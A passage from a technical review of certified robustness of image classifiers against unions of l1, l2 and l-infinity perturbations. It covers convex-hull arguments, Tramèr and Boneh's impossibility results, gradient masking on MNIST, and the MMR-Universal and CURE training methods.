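- l2: eps-2 · √(Σ w_i²), by moving each value in proportion to its weight

If the classifier withstands the l1 and l-infinity attackers, each weight is at most m/eps-1 in absolute value, and the absolute values sum to at most m/eps-inf. Under these limits, the sum of squares is largest when k weights are at the maximum, one more is α times the maximum, and the rest are zero. An l2 attacker then needs a radius of eps-1/√(k + α²) to reduce the margin to zero. This radius does not depend on the number of inputs, d, because the most exposed classifier uses at most k + 1 of them, but the largest l2 ball inside the union shrinks as d grows. At d = 3,072, the hull can hold an l2 ball with up to about 5.3 times the radius of the largest one in the union.

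The next table applies both formulas to four CIFAR-10 budgets, each listed in the order l-infinity, l2, l1. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* uses the first budget, Jiang and colleagues use the second and third, and Croce and Hein (2022) use the fourth.

| Budget | l2 radius inside the l1/l-infinity union | l2 radius inside its hull | l2 radius required |
|---|---|---|---|
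| (2/255, 0.1, 2) | 0.037 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| (8/255, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.036 | 0.177 | 0.5 |
| (8/255, 0.5, 12) | 0.218 | 0.614 | 0.5 |

In the first and last rows, the required l2 ball fits inside the hull, so an affine classifier that withstands the l1 and l-infinity attacks also withstands the l2 attacks. Croce and Hein deliberately chose the first budget to have this property. They took the l-infinity and l2 radii from earlier work, then set eps-1 so that √(eps-1 · eps-inf), which is close to the hull radius, was slightly above eps-2.

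CURE's budgets of (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), by contrast, require an l2 radius almost three times what the hull provides. Take an affine classifier that gives a weight of 1 to 32 input values, ignores the rest, and has a margin of 2. The l1 attacker can lower the margin by 1 and the l-infinity attacker by about 1, so both fail. The l2 attacker can lower it by 0.5 · √32, or 2.83, and succeeds. The l2 ball therefore adds a constraint even for affine classifiers. The l1 radius would have to be about 8 for the hull to contain the l2 ball.

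A ReLU network is affine only within separate regions of the input space. The hull result holds exactly if both balls fit inside the region around the image, which the training method MMR-Universal is designed to achieve. Croce and Hein conjecture that the result also holds approximately for other networks. To test this, they fine-tuned an l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network for three epochs on l1 and l-infinity attacks alone. Its accuracy under l2 attacks at radius 0.5 rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, compared with 67.0% for a network fine-tuned on the strongest of all three attacks. This supports the conjecture at the budget in the last row, where the hull contains the l2 ball, but not at CURE's budgets, where part of the l2 ball lies outside the hull.

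The conjecture does not extend safely to certificates either. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* also evaluates networks trained for provable l-infinity robustness on MNIST, where every l2 adversarial example in the test above lay inside the l-infinity ball. One of these networks had l-infinity certificates for 95.6% of the images, and l2 attacks succeeded on only 2.8%, but the verifier produced no l2 certificates.

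### One l2 ball around the whole union

The geometry also works in the other direction. If one ball encloses the entire union, a certificate for that ball is a union certificate. The farthest point of the l-infinity ball, measured in the l2 norm, moves every value by eps-inf. The farthest point of the l1 ball puts the whole change on one value. The smallest enclosing l2 ball therefore has radius

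R = max( √d · eps-inf, eps-2, eps-1 )

For (2/255, 0.25, 0.5), the three terms are 0.435, 0.25 and 0.5, so R is 0.5. A network's l2 certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is therefore a lower bound on its union certified accuracy at this budget. The converse does not hold, because the enclosing ball contains many perturbations outside the union.

Enclosing balls in the other two norms are not very useful. An l-infinity ball would also need a radius of 0.5, enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. A network can give that grey image only one label, so it could be robust on at most one class, or 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set. An l1 ball would need a radius of 24.1.

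At an l2 radius of 0.5, Jiang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 56.6% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with their own l2 method and 52.2% for a Lipschitz-constrained network by Hu and colleagues. If these figures are right, they are also lower bounds on the networks' union certified accuracies at (2/255, 0.25, 0.5), without any l1 or l-infinity verification. The best network that Jiang and colleagues trained for the union reaches 61.2% there, so their l2-trained network would be surprisingly close, at most 4.6 points behind.

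The 56.6% still needs a direct check, because the tables in the CURE paper give no l-infinity accuracy at 2/255 for that network. For a network trained with the same method at an l2 radius of 0.25, they give only 5.8%. Both figures can be correct, since an l2 ball of radius 0.25 is too small to contain the l-infinity ball. But that would mean that doubling the training radius raised l-infinity robustness at 2/255 from 5.8% to at least 56.6%.

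Another result in the same paper is also hard to reconcile with the l2 figures. Jiang and colleagues state that CURE-Scratch, which they trained from scratch for the union, beat both single-norm networks at every radius they tried. Consider the budget (2/255, 0.5, 1.0):

- CURE-Scratch has l2 certificates at 0.5 for 28.1% of the images, so its union accuracy cannot be higher than that.
- The l2-trained network has l2 certificates for 56.5% and l1 certificates for 75.8%, so at least 32.3% of the images have both. For those images, the l2 certificate also covers l-infinity changes of up to 2.3/255.

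The l2 network should therefore do better at this budget. Either the radii tried for l-infinity did not go this low, or the l-infinity verifier failed to certify images that the l2 certificates already covered, or one of the reported figures is wrong. Running the l-infinity verifier on the l2 network at 2/255 would help determine which.

Small differences in the radius matter for this shortcut. AOL Large, a Lipschitz-constrained network, has l2 certificates at radius 108/255 (0.424). These cover l-infinity changes only up to 1.95/255, just short of the budget's 2/255, and they do not cover the l1 ball of radius 0.5.

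At (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), the shortcut fails because the l-infinity ball alone raises R to 1.74, more than three times the l2 radius in the budget.

### Attackers who mix perturbation types

The enclosing l2 ball is convex, so it also contains the convex hull of the union. A certificate for the ball therefore protects against attackers who mix perturbation types, which an ordinary union certificate may not do.

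Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker mix two perturbation types by using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. For two lp balls with p of at least 1, these mixtures make up exactly the convex hull of the union. Their Claim 3, that mixing does not help the attacker against a linear classifier, therefore also follows from the half-space argument, and it extends to any network that is linear within both balls.

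For non-linear classifiers, the two error rates can differ sharply. Tramèr and Boneh construct an artificial task where some robustness to the union is possible but robustness to mixtures is not. One strong feature, x_0, equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, about 98% of the time. Each of the d weak features, with d at least 200, is random, with mean 2y/√d and variance 1. The l-infinity attacker may change every feature by up to 3/√d, and the l1 attacker may change the features by a total of up to 3.

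An attacker who mixes the two can put two thirds of the budget into l-infinity noise and one third into an l1 change:

1. The noise moves each weak feature by 2/√d, which cancels its mean exactly.
2. The l1 change, now limited to a total of 1, sets the strong feature to zero.

After these two steps, nothing in the input depends on the label, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time. Neither attacker can remove all of that dependence alone. Tramèr and Boneh's classifier for the union predicts the sign of 3 · sign(x_0) + (2/√d) · Σ x_i, where the sum runs over the weak features. It uses only the sign of the strong feature, so an l1 attacker gains nothing by pushing that feature further once the sign has flipped.

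They state that this classifier's error against the union is at most 35%, but their proof underestimates the l1 attacker. It assumes the attacker uses 2 of the 3 units to flip the strong feature, when slightly more than 1 is enough. With the stronger attack, the error is about 37% at d = 200 and falls below 35% only for larger d. This is still below 50%, so the construction still works.

Tramèr and Boneh's trained CIFAR-10 network was much closer to the linear case, although a better mixing attack could widen the small gap they measured.

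Rotations are a different matter. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 4 shows that mixing l-infinity noise with rotations and shifts can be strictly stronger than either, even against a linear classifier. They model a small rotation or shift as swapping the strong feature with one of N positions, and scaling the budget reduces the number of positions within reach. Their proof uses an image with this margin:

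- The margin is 1.1 units.
- Full-strength noise lowers it by 1 unit, so noise alone fails.
- The most damaging swap also lowers it by 1 unit, so a swap alone fails.
- That swap is to a nearby position and needs only a fraction 2/N of the budget. The attacker can make it and still use 1 − 2/N of the noise.

With N = 49, or shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the combined attack lowers the margin by 1.96 units and succeeds easily. The weighted-average argument fails because a smaller rotation budget does not reduce the damage proportionally. Halving an lp change halves its damage to a linear classifier, but a rotation of half the angle can do as much harm as a full one.

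Experiments on trained networks show the same effect. Under attacks from the union, which use either noise or a rotation and shift, accuracy was 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on MNIST. Attacks that combined the two lowered it to 56.0% and 62.6%. These combined attacks tried random rotations and shifts and added noise to each, so a more thorough search might lower accuracy further. Certifying robustness to an attacker who combines rotation with noise therefore requires a certificate for the combined set, not just one for each set separately.

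### A union with too many members to check one by one

A union of three balls is easy to verify one ball at a time, but other non-convex sets have too many parts for that. In an l0 ball, the attacker may change up to t pixels to any values. The ball is therefore a union of boxes, one for each choice of t pixels. For t = 3 and a 784-pixel MNIST image, there are about 80 million boxes.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ_0 Attacks*, use the convex hull instead. They measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. For a pixel at 0.3, brightening it to 0.65 and darkening it to 0.15 both count as one half. The hull consists of all images within the valid pixel range whose fractions sum to at most t, including images with 2t pixels changed halfway, which an attacker limited to t pixels could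 not produce.

A verifier that works with linear bounds loses no precision to the extra images, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. The verifier can therefore compute the exact minimum of each bound over all 80 million boxes at once. It calculates how far each pixel could lower the bound and adds the t largest reductions. If t is 3 and the largest reductions are 5, 1 and 1, the bound falls by 7.

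Dropping the limits on pixel values leaves a simpler shape that resembles an l1 ball. In high dimensions its volume is almost the same as the hull's, but it gives much worse bounds because the attacker can use the whole budget on the most influential pixel. In the example, the bound would fall by 15 instead of 7. As with the l1 and l-infinity balls, the volumes are nearly equal even though the few extreme points that matter differ.

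Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built the hull computation into CoVerD, a complete verifier for l0 attacks, and tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On its hardest benchmarks, the change made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

The same fact about linear functions applies to the union of l1, l2 and l-infinity balls. A verifier that used a single linear bound for all three would in effect certify their convex hull, which includes every mixture of perturbations from the three balls. That is a stronger guarantee than union robustness, but a network can be robust on the union and still fail on the hull, as in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task. Running the verifier separately for each norm avoids this stricter requirement because each ball gets its own bounds.

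## Why robustness to one perturbation type does not carry over to another

A network with many certificates in one ball can have few on the union for three different reasons:

- The data may contain a conflict, so that every classifier that withstands one type of change is vulnerable to another. No training method could then reach a high union accuracy at that budget.
- The training may have covered only one norm. Adding the other norms to the training would help.
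- The verifier may be too weak. The network withstands every change in the union, but the program cannot prove it.

Certified accuracy drops in all three cases, so identifying the cause also requires attack results and comparisons with networks trained on the other norms.

### Artificial data with a built-in conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a conflict in the data is possible. They used the artificial task described above, which has one strong feature and d weak ones, but with a different perturbation budget. Each weak feature has mean y·η and variance 1, where y is the label and η = α/√d for some constant α.

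Let α = 2 and d = 10,000, and let the strong feature equal the label 97.7% of the time. Each weak feature then has a mean of 0.02 or −0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, so one alone barely helps predict the label. Their sum has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, as often as the strong feature does.

The l-infinity attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04. This moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.96, leaving its sign unchanged, but shifts the sum of the weak features by 400, from a mean of 200 to −200. The l1 attacker can change the features by a total of at most 2. This is enough to move the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it can shift the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

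Error rates in percent:

| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity attack | l1 attack | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 2.3 | 2.3 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 2.3 | 97.7 | 2.4 | 50.1 |
| Always +1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

By Theorem 1, no classifier can do better than the last row. The average error is at least 1/2 at radii 2η for l-infinity and 2 for l1. The union error is never smaller than the average, so it is also at least 1/2. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

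The proof compares two altered inputs:

1. An input with label +1 after the l-infinity attack. Its strong feature still follows the distribution for +1, but its weak features now follow the distribution for −1.
2. An input with label −1 after the l1 attack. The attack has reversed its strong feature, which now follows the distribution for +1, while its weak features still follow the distribution for −1.

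These inputs have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true with the labels swapped, so the accuracies under these two attacks add up to 100%. Better attacks could only lower that sum.

The l1 change alters a single entry, so its size is 2 in every lp norm. The same proof therefore rules out robustness to l-infinity noise of 2η together with l2 changes of radius 2. Tramèr and Boneh extend their analysis to other dual pairs, those with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. The extension does not cover l2, which is its own dual, because reversing every weak feature takes an l2 change of 2α (4 in the example) regardless of d, so the weak features do not become more fragile as d grows.

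The result depends heavily on the radii. If the l-infinity radius is 3/√d instead of the 4/√d used here, the noise can no longer fully reverse the weak features. The non-linear classifier described earlier then has a union error of about 37% at d = 200, even against an l1 attacker with a radius of 3 instead of 2. Theorem 1 therefore shows that l1 and l-infinity robustness exclude each other once each attacker can completely reverse one group of features, but not that they do so in general.

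Theorem 2 gives a similar limit for l-infinity noise and rotations. Tramèr and Boneh treat a small rotation or shift as a swap of the strong feature with one of N positions, and they let the strong feature vary around y with variance 1/α². A classifier can withstand the swaps by ignoring those N positions, but it then depends on weak features that l-infinity noise can reverse. If it uses the strong feature, a swap can hide that feature among the others. The average error is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), a bound that approaches the error rate of random guessing as N grows.

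The proof shows that after a random swap, the input is hard to distinguish from one in which every feature is weak, whether the strong feature pointed to +1 or to −1. The attacker can therefore choose swaps that leave an input almost indistinguishable from one whose strong feature had the opposite sign. For N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, separate classifiers for each attack have errors below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%. Tramèr and Boneh estimated the 42.5% figure numerically from 100,000 samples.

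### From artificial data to images

Tramèr and Boneh point out that such distributions are much simpler than real data and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that networks learn superficial image statistics that share some properties with these distributions.

A conflict as strict as that of Theorem 1 is unlikely at the perturbation budgets usually used for images. It would require a cat with faint noise and a dog with a few altered pixels to become the same picture, yet a person can still tell them apart. If images do contain a conflict, it more likely concerns the features that a network can learn from a limited training set. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on two attack types at once, and these networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may rely more on memorization because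 they fail to find features robust to both attacks.

To measure the trade-off on real images, they trained one network on each attack type alone and others on several types. One of their methods trains on the strongest attack for each image. The table gives union accuracy under attack in percent, on 1,000 test images. The ceiling is the accuracy of the weakest specialist, the most that a single network could reach on the union by matching them all:

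| Dataset and attack types | Trained on l-infinity only | Trained on the strongest attack | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 16.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and rotations | 8.7 | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| MNIST, l-infinity and rotations | 0.2 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| MNIST, l-infinity, l2 and l1 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 71.8 |

The CIFAR-10 radii were 4/255 for l-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for l1. The MNIST budget was (0.3, 2, 10). "Rotations" here means turns of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels.

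Most of the loss comes from not training on the other perturbation type. In the first row, the l-infinity network is 49.8 points below the ceiling, and training on both attacks recovers 44.7 of them. If the specialists are as good as training can make them, a conflict between the two kinds of robustness could explain at most the remaining 5.1 points. The remainder is 5 to 8 points across the first three rows, in line with the 5 to 10 points of extra error that Tramèr and Boneh describe as usual.

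Most of the 5.1-point remainder in the first row comes from lower accuracy against the individual attacks. The network trained on both scores 65.7% against l-infinity attacks and 62.5% against l1 attacks, while the specialists score 71.0% and 66.2%. The other 1.4 points come from images that withstand l1 attacks but not l-infinity attacks. This does not prove that the data contain a conflict, because a larger network or more training images might close the gap. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy also has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

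Robustness also carries over better in one direction than the other. Tramèr and Boneh's l1-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 53.4% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and 53.1% on the union, compared with 16.4% for the l-infinity-trained network. On MNIST, however, their l1-trained network fell to 0.0% accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 0.3.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

The last row of the table has a much larger remainder, 19.4 points, on the easier of the two datasets. This is partly due to gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient of the loss does not help an attack find them.

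Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the first layer of the l-infinity-trained network. It contains threshold filters whose output is zero until a pixel exceeds 0.3 and then rises steeply. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so l-infinity noise of up to 0.3 never activates these filters. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD cannot use it to choose which pixels to change.

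Decision-based attacks use only the network's decisions, so they do not need its gradient. In the l2 ball, the l-infinity network's accuracy was 78.1% under PGD, higher than the 74.7% of the network trained on l2 attacks, but it was 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which is decision-based. In the l1 ball, its accuracy fell from 66.9% under a gradient-based attack to 15.0% under a decision-based one.

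The networks trained on all three norms developed the same threshold filters. Because the training used gradient-based attacks, masking the gradient lowered the training loss without making the network robust. The network in the table scored 75.7% under l2 PGD but 56.0% when each image was tested against the strongest of three l2 attacks. A second network, trained on the average loss over the three attacks, reached a union accuracy of 49.9%. The MNIST result is therefore poor evidence of a conflict in the data.

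Tramèr and Boneh proposed either training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified defences to several perturbation types. Gradient masking does not affect a sound bound on the loss, because the bound holds whether or not an attack can find the worst point. Tramèr and Boneh expected the provable guarantees to be much weaker than the robustness measured with attacks, and expected this gap to widen with several perturbation types.

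### Certified training for a single norm

Certified training has the same problem when it covers only one norm. Jiang and colleagues trained networks with SABR for l-infinity and with their own adaptation of SABR for l2. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| Dataset and budget | Trained for | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.3, 1.0, 2.0) | l-infinity | 92.1 | 69.6 | 38.9 | 38.5 |
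| | l2 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255, 0.5, 1.0) | l-infinity | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| | l2 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet (1/255, 36/255, 72/255) | l-infinity | 19.4 | 19.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| | l2 | 2.9 | 30.6 | 23.5 | 2.9 |

TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All but one of the certified accuracies for it in the original table are multiples of 1/170 after rounding, which suggests the verifier ran on 170 images. The 2.9% would then be five images.

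On CIFAR-10, the network trained for l-infinity robustness is certified on six times as many inputs under l-infinity perturbations as under l2 perturbations. Much of the reason for its low union score must be that it was not trained for the other norms, since the same architecture reaches a union score of 29.3% when trained for several norms.

The zeros in the l2 rows are harder to interpret. On MNIST, they probably reflect real vulnerability. Tramèr and Boneh's l2-trained network, though trained at a larger l2 radius, kept only 0.4% accuracy under l-infinity attacks of the same size, 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the zeros may be partly due to the verifier's limitations. The l2 method trains on boxes 100,000 times smaller than the l2 radius, which makes it almost the same as adversarial training, and adversarially trained networks are hard to certify. Certified accuracies alone cannot distinguish between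 these explanations.

Attacks in different norms also produce different examples, so training on one type gives a network little practice with the others. The overlap test in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, some of whose results appear above, covered four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. It also gives these shares:

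- l1 examples inside the l2 ball: 4.5% on MNIST, 7.4% on Fashion-MNIST and none on the other two
- l2 examples inside the l1 ball: none on any dataset
- l-infinity examples inside the l2 ball: none on any dataset
- l2 examples inside the l-infinity ball: 100% on Fashion-MNIST, as on MNIST, but only 0.3% on traffic signs

Some of the zeros are almost guaranteed by how the attacks work. An l-infinity attack usually moves most pixels by the full radius, because changing more pixels does not increase the l-infinity norm. On MNIST, moving only ten pixels by 0.1 gives an l2 norm of 0.32, which is outside the l2 ball of radius 0.3. The example then counts as non-overlapping even if a smaller change, inside both balls, would also have fooled the network.

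### Public networks tested in several norms

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested for the same weakness in ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks built to withstand attacks. All ten came from its l-infinity ranking at 8/255, and their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 43.2% to 71.1%. Accuracy under attack was on average 23.5 points lower in the worst norm than in l-infinity, and l1 was the weakest norm.

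The direction is credible, since it matches the drop from 71.0% to 16.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's l-infinity network, but there are several reasons not to rely on the size:

- The experiment used four l1 radii between 1 and 10 and five l2 radii between 0.1 and 2, and the description does not tie the 23.5 points to any of them. The drop could be much larger or smaller at another radius.
- The same number appears with three meanings. In the results it is the average drop from l-infinity to the worst norm, in a figure caption it is the drop for the best networks, and in the abstract it is the gap between average and worst-case robustness. The results give that last gap as 11.2 points.
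- The worst-case score is the lowest accuracy over the norms, which is only an upper limit on union accuracy.
- A single attack, EAD, covers the l1 ball. This may matter little, because on Tramèr and Boneh's l-infinity network EAD alone left 17.6% accuracy and all their l1 attacks together left 16.4%.

Talluri also checked the networks for gradient masking, but the main test looks for unusually large gradients. The MNIST networks above had zero gradients, so that test alone would miss this kind of masking.

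### Robust under attack but impossible to certify

A certificate may be missing because the network was not trained for that perturbation type or because the verifier is weak. Telling which requires both attack results and certificates for the same network. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* reports both. The next table covers networks trained for l-infinity with a certified training method by Wong and Kolter. Each cell gives the percentage of images on which an attack succeeded, then the percentage without a certificate. The true robust error lies between the two.

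| Dataset and budget | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1, 0.3, 1) | 4.4 / 4.4 | 2.8 / 100 | 3.6 / 100 | 4.8 / 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST (0.1, 0.3, 1) | 32.4 / 32.4 | 30.5 / 99.2 | 42.7 / 100 | 43.6 / 100 |
| Traffic signs (4/255, 0.2, 3) | 36.1 / 36.6 | 41.1 / 77.7 | 87.8 / 100 | 87.8 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255, 0.1, 2) | 46.6 / 48.0 | 39.9 / 66.1 | 51.9 / 100 | 51.9 / 100 |

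All four networks have a union certified accuracy of zero, but for different reasons. On traffic signs, l1 attacks succeed on 87.8% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could certify no more than 12.2%, and the network needs different training. On MNIST, attacks from the union of perturbation types succeed on 4.8% of the images, so the true union accuracy could be as high as 95.2%.

The verifiers were much stronger for l-infinity than for the other norms. One, by Wong and Kolter, works for l1, l2 and l-infinity but gives loose bounds. The other, by Tjeng and colleagues, solves a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can find the exact answer but is too slow without preprocessing that is effective only for l-infinity, so Croce and Hein used it only for that norm, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

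The MNIST network is the best candidate for a verifier failure, but gradient masking could also explain its low attack figures. Like Tramèr and Boneh's masked network, it was trained for l-infinity on mostly black images. The l2 figure of 2.8% is more trustworthy because the l2 tests included the gradient-free Linear Region Attack. The l1 tests used only PGD and FAB, which both follow gradients. A decision-based l1 attack would show whether the l1 figure of 3.6% is too low.

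Changing the training method can also help. With the same verifiers, a network trained with MMR-Universal received union certificates for most MNIST images. An MNIST network trained on attacks in all three norms received none, although its attack success rate on the union was 4.9%.

Certificates sometimes carry over to another norm. Wong and Kolter's method, applied to l2, produced an MNIST network with l-infinity certificates at radius 0.1 for 89.7% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the l2 network had l2 certificates for 50.7% of the images and l-infinity certificates at radius 2/255 for 45.3%. Jiang and colleagues found zeros for their l2 networks at larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, so their result does not apply to all l2 training at all radii.

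The same two l2 networks had no l1 certificates, although l1 attacks succeeded on only 2.4% of the MNIST images. Three other l2-trained networks, one for Fashion-MNIST and two for traffic signs, had certificates in every norm for 13% to 19% of the images. The paper's claim that provably robust models for one norm come without any guarantee for the others is slightly too strong given its own figures.

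## Training a network for the union: from the definition to a loss function

Much of the missing union robustness described so far comes from training on one norm only. The obvious remedy is to put the whole union into the training objective:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ in S_1 ∪ ... ∪ S_n of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

A standard PGD attack cannot search this set directly, because each norm needs its own steps and its own projection back into the ball. Researchers in adversarial training developed several methods to address this, and Jiang and colleagues later adapted three of them for certified training.

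### Strategies from adversarial training

Tramèr and Boneh proposed the two simplest strategies, and both run a separate attack for each norm. The average strategy trains on all the attacked images, weighting every norm equally. The maximum strategy trains only on the attacked image with the highest loss, which solves the union problem exactly if each attack finds the worst point in its ball. If the attacks on one image raise the loss to 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, the average strategy trains on all three, including the two that do little damage, while the maximum strategy trains only on the third.

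Maini and colleagues merge the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes a single gradient, uses it to find the best l-infinity, l2 and l1 moves, projects each result into its own ball, and continues from the projected point with the highest loss. The search can therefore switch between balls partway through.

An option that takes less compute is to attack each batch of images in one randomly chosen norm, as Madaan and colleagues do in stochastic adversarial training (SAT). In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2022) choose only between l1 and l-infinity, because the convex hull of those two balls contains the l2 ball at the l2 budget they use. Their method, E-AT, picks each norm with a probability proportional to its recent error rate. If the network fails on 60% of l1 attacks and 40% of l-infinity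 attacks, E-AT picks l1 for the next batch with a probability of 60%.

RAMP adds logit pairing, an idea from a 2018 paper by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. Logit pairing penalizes a network for giving different outputs on two versions of the same image. Jiang and Singh apply it to the versions produced by attacks in two different norms.

The next table shows the union accuracy under attack, in percent, that Croce and Hein measured for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at (8/255, 0.5, 12). The fine-tuned networks all started from the l-infinity network in the first row.

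| Strategy | Seconds per epoch | Three epochs of fine-tuning | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 151 | 7.7 (before fine-tuning) | 6.3 |
| SAT | 161 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| E-AT | 160 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| MSD | 306 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Maximum | 466 | 42.2 | 44.0 |
| Average | 479 | 40.6 | 40.1 |

Including the other norms matters far more than how one combines them. The average strategy takes the longest and does slightly worse than SAT, which takes a third of the time. Maini and colleagues reported a clear lead for MSD, 47.0% against 40.6% for the simpler combinations at almost the same budget. The table shows no such lead over the maximum strategy, so the earlier result probably depended on how well the separate attacks worked.

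### MMR-Universal: pushing boundaries away

*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the first deterministic method for the union. It relies instead on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine. As long as no ReLU switches between active and zero, every logit and every ReLU's input is a weighted sum of the network's input values plus a constant. Inputs with the same pattern of active ReLUs form a region with flat sides, and one forward pass is enough to work out the weights and constants for that region.

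Two kinds of flat surface limit what one can prove inside the region. At a region boundary, some ReLU's input reaches zero, and the affine formula stops being valid. At a decision boundary, the correct logit ties with another one. The lp distances from the image x to these surfaces are:

- region boundary of hidden unit j: |v_j · x + a_j| / ‖v_j‖_q
- decision boundary with class s: (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖v_c − v_s‖_q

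Here v and a are the weights and constants in the region, c is the correct class, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The denominator is the largest absolute weight for l1 and the sum of the absolute weights for l-infinity.

The distance to the nearest surface, whether a region boundary or a decision boundary, is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, since the network's prediction cannot change before that point. The bound is exact when the nearest surface is a decision boundary.

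Theorem 4.1 turns the l1 and l-infinity distances into a guarantee for every lp norm in between:

1. Let ρ_1 be the l1 distance to the nearest surface of either kind, and ρ_∞ the l-infinity distance.
2. No surface then cuts into the l1 ball of radius ρ_1 or the l-infinity ball of radius ρ_∞.
3. Each surface is flat and has both balls on the same side, so their convex hull lies on that side too.
4. The network is therefore affine, and its answer correct, throughout the hull. It is robust in every lp ball that fits inside.

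The radius comes from the hull formula in Theorem 3.1, with ρ_1 and ρ_∞ in place of the budget:

distance to the nearest adversarial example in lp ≥ ρ_1 / (k + α^q)^(1/q)

As before, k and α are the whole and fractional parts of the ratio ρ_1/ρ_∞.

One example is the two-input network from the introduction to IBP, with its margin changed to h1 + h2 − 0.5. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1 and the margin is 2·x1 − 0.5, or 1.5.

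| Surface | l1 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| Either hidden unit switches off | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| The margin reaches zero | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 |

So ρ_1 is 0.75 and ρ_∞ is 0.5. Their ratio of 1.5 gives k = 1 and α = 0.5, and the guaranteed l2 radius is 0.75/√1.25, or 0.67. The nearest adversarial example in l2 is 0.75 away. Without the convex hull, the union of the two balls would guarantee only 0.56.

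During training, MMR-Universal adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss that pushes the surfaces away from each training image. For each of the two norms, l1 and l-infinity, the penalty is

λ_p · [ average of max(0, 1 − d/γ_p) over the k_B nearest region boundaries + the same average over all decision boundaries ]

where d is the distance to a boundary and γ_p the distance the training aims for. A boundary farther away than γ_p adds nothing. If the network misclassifies the image, the distance to at least one decision boundary is negative, which raises the penalty further. The formula has no l2 term, because the hull takes care of l2.

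Croce and Hein got the best results with γ_p between one and two times the radius they wanted to certify. They also penalized many region boundaries at once, reducing the number during training from 20% of the number of hidden units to 5%. Moving many boundaries widens the region faster than moving only the nearest one, and it also widens the neighbouring regions. This helps because the final certificates come from separate verifiers that can analyse points beyond the region around the image. When a ReLU's boundary is far enough away that the ReLU cannot switch within the ball, the verifier has fewer cases to split.

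To certify the union, both norms need the penalty. On MNIST, Croce and Hein combined the penalty for one norm with adversarial training for the other. With the penalty on l1, the network had no l-infinity certificates, and with the penalty on l-infinity, it had no l1 or l2 certificates. Yet attacks from the union succeeded on only 9.4% and 5.6% of the images, respectively. Croce and Hein did not use the exact l-infinity verifier for these networks, so the l-infinity result for the first network may be too pessimistic.

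The method reduces clean accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 47.0%, compared with 34.6% when the penalty covered only l-infinity and 40.9% when it covered only l2. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers and 100 further hidden units, and a larger architecture brought no significant improvement. Croce and Hein write in their 2022 paper that their approach works only for small architectures and relatively small radii.

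The MMR-Universal network for CIFAR-10 had deterministic union certificates for 35.4% of the test images years before CURE, so Jiang and colleagues are wrong to call CURE the first deterministic framework for certified robustness in several norms. They do not cite MMR-Universal, although two papers they cite, by Maini and colleagues and by Croce and Hein, describe it as a provable defence for all lp norms. CURE's contribution is training on interval bounds for more than one norm, with a deeper network and mostly larger l2 radii.

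### CURE's three basic losses

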